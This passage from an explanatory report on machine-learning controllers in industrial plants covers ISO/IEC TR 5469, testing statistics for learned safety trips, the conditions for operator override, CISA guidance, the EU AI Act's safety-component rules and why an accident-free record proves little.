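All the systems described so far use conventional logic to guard against a learned controller. Machine learning could also be used within the safety function, for instance as a neural network that decides when to cut off the steam. Established safety standards do not cover this use, and some forbid it, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, and it classifies uses of AI by their connection to the safety function.

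| Level | Role of the AI | Example for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make automatic decisions | A network decides when to cut off the steam |
| A2 | In the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network checks the shutoff valve for wear |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool helps engineers write the trip logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller makes trips more frequent |
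| D | Outside and kept separate, so it cannot affect the function | A model forecasts next month's steam price |

The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, as the learned controller in the worked example does. For levels A to C, the report allows learning only during development, so a controller that retrains every day on the live plant, as BCOOLER did, would be hard to fit into level C.

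TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but extra methods can compensate. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. A simple formula with a few fitted constants might fall into class I, because engineers can check every constant. A large neural network is more likely to fall into class II or III.

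Ladkin, a safety engineer, objects in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that the scheme describes an AI component as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults to make a prediction, whereas the network in an adaptive controller sends commands to the equipment. But the passage Ladkin quotes differs from the text of the Indian edition, which describes a model and its parameters. That description also fits a network that moves a valve, so part of the objection may apply to an earlier draft. The broader concern has some support in the published text, where a note says that the main diagram omits the feedback loops of AI systems closely tied to decisions.

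One argument against a learned trip is that it is harder to verify than conventional safety software. Engineers can check conventional software against a written specification and trace each decision through the code, but a network's behavior comes from its training data, which may contain few or no examples of the rare events it has to catch. TR 5469 warns that further training can worsen this problem by giving common conditions more weight than extreme ones, and that each update moves the system away from the version engineers tested. CISA says AI systems may not meet the strict standards for safety certification.

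Testing can replace some of the missing explanation, but it takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a learned trip fails at most 0.5% of the time, engineers would need about 600 independent tests without a failure (0.995<sup>600</sup> ≈ 0.05). Under conventional control, the reactor needs its trip about once in a century, so nearly all the tests would have to come from a simulator, which may be inaccurate. Engineers would have to repeat the tests after any retraining. Ladkin notes that using statistical methods to evaluate safety software is controversial even in principle.

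The case for using machine learning in safety systems is that a pressure trip responds only to pressure, while a model that compares temperature, cooling and feed rate might detect unreacted material building up long before any single reading crosses a limit. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, that anyone who used AI in a safety system today would have to explain why they took the risk. Kindermann added that they might one day have to explain why they had not used it, if it would have prevented an accident.

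A cautious compromise is to let a learned detector trigger shutdowns but never block one. If it misses a danger, the conventional trip still works. The gain may be small for hazards that already have a trip, because the detector and the trip use the same shutoff valve. In the reactor, the sensor and logic solver account for 0.00175 of the 0.005 probability of failure. If the detector caught 80% of the cases they missed, the total would fall only to 0.0036. The detector would help more with hazards that have no trip.

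False alarms limit even this use. A detector that checks the reactor every minute and gives a false alarm once in a million checks would cause about one unnecessary shutdown every two years. If a real emergency required a shutdown once in 100 years, there would be around 50 false shutdowns for each real one, and each would carry the risks of a restart. When there is time, the detector could warn an operator instead.

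### Standards still in draft

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, that will set requirements. According to their project entries, they dropped a single-document version on May 6, 2024, and registered Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a new project the same day. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, ended on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

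Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, a notice for a webinar on June 30, 2026, still described the specification as a draft that could change. The speaker, Jordan Punch, is a voting member of the working group. According to the notice, TS 22440 is expected to be the first international standard written specifically for the functional safety of industrial AI, with uses that include safety monitoring and detecting unusual conditions.

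According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 of the specification covers AI inside safety functions, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect a system that uses AI. Most plants with learned controllers would need the last of these. Engineers would use the specification alongside existing safety standards.

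Other industries are also moving slowly. A 2021 report on machine learning in machinery excludes safety systems that use AI, according to the AI Standards Hub (2021). CENELEC's *Railway Applications* describes a draft amendment on AI, sent out for comment in April 2026, that adds guidance to the European railway software standard without changing its core technical requirements. For now, engineers who want to use a learned trip have to build their own case that it is safe. If they add a learned controller instead, they can still rely on a conventional trip, provided that they redo the hazard study and the layer calculation.

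## Human override, official rules and the accident record

If harm does not trigger a safety trip, an operator might still notice it and switch off the learned controller. Plant owners rely on this and government agencies recommend planning for it, but there is little published evidence of how well it works with learned controllers.

### What an operator needs in order to take over

An operator has to notice the controller's mistake, understand it well enough to choose a better action, and take that action in time for it to work. The operator also needs the authority to switch the controller off and the skill to run the process without it.

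Override fails if any one of these five conditions is missing. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, override would work only 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). The layer calculation for the reactor assumed that operators respond to nine alarms in ten, which would require each condition to hold about 98% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because the conditions affect one another. For instance, an operator who is out of practice also takes longer to understand the problem.

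False alarms make mistakes harder to notice. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors, and advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a controller makes a decision every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. Monitoring software flags 99% of the dangerous decisions and 1% of the harmless ones. The operator then gets about 350 false warnings a year and three or four real ones. After a few months, the operator has good reason to expect the next warning to be false.

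A controller that rarely causes alarms can lead operators to rely on it too heavily. CISA writes that people who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. It suggests training staff to check the software against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. In the Google and Trane trials, a chiller's sensor and the main water sensor disagreed by 2 °F. A technician with a third thermometer could have found out which one was wrong.

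Operators have not always understood a controller's decisions or known whether they could override them. Google's operators were puzzled by a correct decision their controller made during a tornado watch, and operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop theirs.

The published accounts of these two controllers give no measured takeover times. A plant could measure them in a training simulator by making the simulated controller fail without warning, sometimes through a stuck sensor and sometimes through a plausible but wrong setpoint. Staff would record when each operator noticed, when they switched to manual control and whether the process stayed within its limits. To support the assumption of one failure in ten with 95% confidence, the plant would need 29 successful takeovers in a row (0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.05). The tests would also need to include operators who had not run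 the process by hand for a year.

### Minutes in a cooling hall, seconds on a grid

The time available depends mainly on how quickly the process can reach a dangerous state. In a data center, it is roughly

time = heat capacity × permitted temperature rise / server power

Suppose a controller wrongly stops the chillers for a hall with 1 MW of servers. The hall contains 2,000 cubic meters of air, which takes about 2.4 megajoules to warm by 1 °C. The air alone would warm by 10 °C in 24 seconds, but the servers and the building absorb some of the heat, so the real rise would be slower. If the pumps and fans keep running and the cooling circuit holds 50 cubic meters of chilled water, the water warms by 1 °C every 3.5 minutes. With a margin of 6 °C, the operator has about 21 minutes to respond.

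The operator of a distillation column can have a similar amount of time to intervene. Suppose a wrong valve position makes the liquid level rise by 1 percentage point a minute, with an alarm at 60% and serious trouble at 80%. The operator has 20 minutes after the alarm to stop the rise. Responding to the alarm takes 3 minutes, finding the cause 6, phoning for permission 5 and moving the valves 1, and the level keeps rising for another 4. That adds up to 19 minutes, which leaves 1 to spare. An operator who is out of practice and needs 4 more minutes to find the cause would be too late. Giving operators permission in advance would save 5 minutes with almost no downside.

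Grids have the widest range. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, describe about 140 primary and backup transmission control centers in the United States, which process data from substations every few seconds while operators make decisions minute by minute. This is fast enough for many overloaded lines, but too slow for the first moments after a large loss of generation. Without help from other plants, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

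normal frequency × lost power / (2 × H × running capacity)

where H, the inertia constant, measures how long the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply full output. On a 60 Hz grid with 60,000 MW of running capacity and an H of 4 seconds, the sudden loss of 3,000 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.375 Hz per second. If relays start to disconnect customers at 59.3 Hz, they act after about 1.9 seconds. The control room's data may not even have refreshed by then.

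### What data-center operators would allow

Uptime Institute (2025) asked data-center owners and operators which operational decisions they would let an AI system make if it had been adequately trained on historical data. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers to the same question a year later.

| Decision | 2025 (630 responses) | 2026 (613 responses) |
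|---|---|---|
| Analyze sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predict maintenance needs | 70% | 65% |
| Write operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Control equipment, for example through setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Arrange staff shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Respondents' support for AI is highest for tasks that leave decisions about the equipment to a person. But physical risk does not fully explain their answers, since more of them would let AI control equipment than let it arrange staff shifts.

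The changes between the two years are mostly small. The fall from 35% to 31% may be chance, because samples of this size would differ by 4 points or more about one time in eight even if opinion had stayed the same. The share who expect AI to lower the risk of human error fell more, from 51% to 40%. Donnellan and colleagues think operators are reacting to repeated reports of errors by AI systems in businesses. The survey did not specify a type of AI, so some respondents may have had chatbots in mind instead of software that adjusts a chiller. Donnellan and colleagues expect the answers to change as more operators use specialist tools.

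The 2026 survey also found that, on average, more than 90% of respondents were very or mostly confident in their operational data. That confidence may be justified at many sites, but an operator who trusts a faulty thermometer has no reason to override a controller that uses the same reading. BCOOLER's developers found faulty sensor data at sites that had been running normally.

### The guidance from nine agencies

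In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies issued guidance based on four principles. First, owners should understand the technology and train their staff. Second, they should ask whether AI suits the task better than an established tool. Third, they should assign responsibility for the system and test it away from the live plant before deploying it there. Fourth, they should build in human oversight and a safe way for the system to fail.

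CISA calls the loss of accuracy from distribution shift "model drift". It recommends logging the system's inputs and outputs, watching for unusual behavior and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI, but it doesn't suggest values for those thresholds. For a refinery controller, one threshold might be a forecast error that stays at twice its usual size for a day. CISA also advises updating models continuously with new data, which can correct drift but also replaces the version that engineers tested. To address this, it recommends validating models in a simulated environment before deploying them, which depends on an accurate simulator.

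CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. Taken strictly, this would discourage most of the closed-loop controllers at Google, Yokkaichi and Big West Oil. CISA also describes a more practical arrangement for some active systems, in which a safety threshold, another sensor's reading or a change in the plant's state brings in a person. For example, to save the operator's attention for unusual cases, a controller might move a tank's setpoint between 58 and 62 °C by itself but need approval whenever two thermometers disagree by more than 2 °C.

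CISA writes that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. An operator with two seconds to react cannot carry much of that responsibility, so most of it falls on the people who designed and approved the system.

CISA advises that an AI system should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations, and that the plant should then return to conventional automation or manual control. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA also suggests that owners negotiate the ability to switch off AI features in equipment they buy, and that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can take inappropriate action. If vendors did this, operators could learn about near misses at other plants that use the same software.

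CISA's firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Its reason is that AI can invent plausible but false information. It also notes that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different answers. An engineer testing a safety trip needs it to respond the same way every time.

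The guidance is voluntary. Both of its worked examples are about software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance, so the owner of a closed-loop controller has to work out how to apply the principles.

### The EU AI Act and safety components

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirements for these safety components were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late. High-risk AI in certain regulated products has until August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028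 as the year the law takes full effect.

The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for purposes such as optimization, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Most learned controllers are meant to save energy or increase output, so their classification depends on what happens when they fail. A controller like BCOOLER would probably not be classed as high-risk if its failure only made an office uncomfortably warm. The same software might be high-risk in a district heating network if a failure could leave a hospital cold in winter.

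Chemical plants and refineries are not on the list of critical infrastructure, so a learned controller on a European butadiene column would not be high-risk under this heading, however dangerous its mistakes could be. It might still come under the rules for regulated products. For machinery, the amendment removed most of the Act's direct requirements and gave the Commission the power to add matching ones to machinery law.

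The European Commission has published draft guidelines with examples. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if its operator is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another.

The Commission's draft classifies a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing center and an AI pressure sensor in a water supply as high-risk. A system that forecasts electricity demand to optimize the grid is not high-risk, provided other systems handle the core safety functions. The draft also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes from the high-risk category. The Commission acknowledges that errors in this system could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but sees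 no direct link between the system and the harm.

That is a weak reason for excluding grid forecasts, because an indirect link can still be strong. In the earlier reserve example, a biased forecast made a shortfall about a hundred times as likely. A practical argument for the exclusion is that grid operators use many forecasts, hold reserves against their errors and employ people to check them, and applying the full requirements to every forecast would be expensive. A rule based on how much the grid relies on a forecast would fit the risk better than one based on whether the link is direct.

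The distinction between high-risk and other software is also hard to apply. The draft counts software as high-risk if it detects unusual patterns in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. It excludes similar software that flags anomalies for an operator to check. The Commission wrote the draft before the new definition became law, so the final wording may differ.

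High-risk systems already in use before December 2, 2027, are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This gives owners a reason to install a controller before the deadline and then change it as little as possible. However, a controller may need regular retraining to correct for model drift, and it would lose the exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change.

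The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The provider of an optimizer outside that class does not have this duty under the Act, even if the optimizer contributes to an accident.

### What the accident record leaves out

The published accounts of the learned controllers at Google, Yokkaichi and Big West Oil, and of the Google and Trane trials, mention no injury, fire or explosion caused by the software. This is mildly reassuring about those sites, but such an accident could have happened elsewhere and gone unreported. Most of the accounts come from owners and suppliers describing projects that worked, and a company that removed a controller after something went wrong would have less reason to write about it.

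Other accidents could be missing from the record because companies keep them private. Uptime Institute writes that data-center outages are often under-reported or disclosed with few details. Donnellan and colleagues write that the few organizations with experience of specialized AI are reluctant to share their results because they fear helping competitors.

An accident can also appear in the record without any mention of the model. In its 2025 survey, Uptime Institute asked operators for the main cause of their latest serious outage. The categories included power, cooling, network and fire, but none was specific to AI or control software. If a learned controller chose a bad setpoint and a hall overheated, the operator would probably report a cooling failure. In a chemical plant, an investigator might blame a stuck valve without asking why the reactor had been running unusually cold for three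 weeks.

CISA recommends logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Without such a log, an investigator may find that a setpoint changed but not whether an operator or the learned controller changed it. Even a company that knows a model was involved may have no legal duty to report it.

### Why a clean record proves little

Even a complete record with no accidents would say little about rare ones. Suppose accidents happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per plant-year. The probability of seeing none in N plant-years is

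P(no accidents) = e<sup>−λN</sup>

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e<sup>−λN</sup> = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / N ≈ 3 / N

Four years without an accident on one column give an upper bound of 0.75 accidents a year, or one every 16 months. If a supplier's 100 controllers had each run for three years without an accident, the total would be 300 controller-years and the upper bound would be 0.01 accidents a year. Showing that the rate is below 10<sup>−5</sup>, the target in the layer calculation, would take 300,000 accident-free plant-years, or 1,000 plants running for 300 years each.

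The table gives the chance that 300 plant-years pass without an accident for several true rates.

| True accident rate per plant-year | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99.7% |
| 0.0001 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 74% |
| 0.01 | 5% |

A controller ten times as dangerous as the target allows would still have a clean record 97% of the time, and one a hundred times as dangerous would have a clean record about 75% of the time.

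Missing reports further weaken the evidence. If only one accident in ten becomes publicly known as a learned-controller accident, the upper bound rises from 3/N to 30/N, and the 300,000 plant-years become 3 million. The formula also assumes that the plants are similar and the software stays the same, so a controller's earlier years provide weaker evidence after engineers retrain it.

Directly proving that a conventional controller, such as a PID loop, is safe would also take 300,000 years, so the lack of such proof for learned controllers does not mean they are unusually dangerous. Engineers use the layer calculation instead because staff can test each layer of protection separately.

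For a learned controller, that calculation depends on the rate of dangerous deviations, which is uncertain but which companies could measure much sooner than the accident rate. If 30 similar plants ran for a year without a dangerous deviation, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.1 a year per plant, the figure used for conventional control in the reactor example. Companies would have to count and publish the trips, rejected commands and manual takeovers at their plants. ENEOS Materials reported no manual takeovers in its 35-day run, but by the same rule the takeover rate could still be as high as 31 a year.
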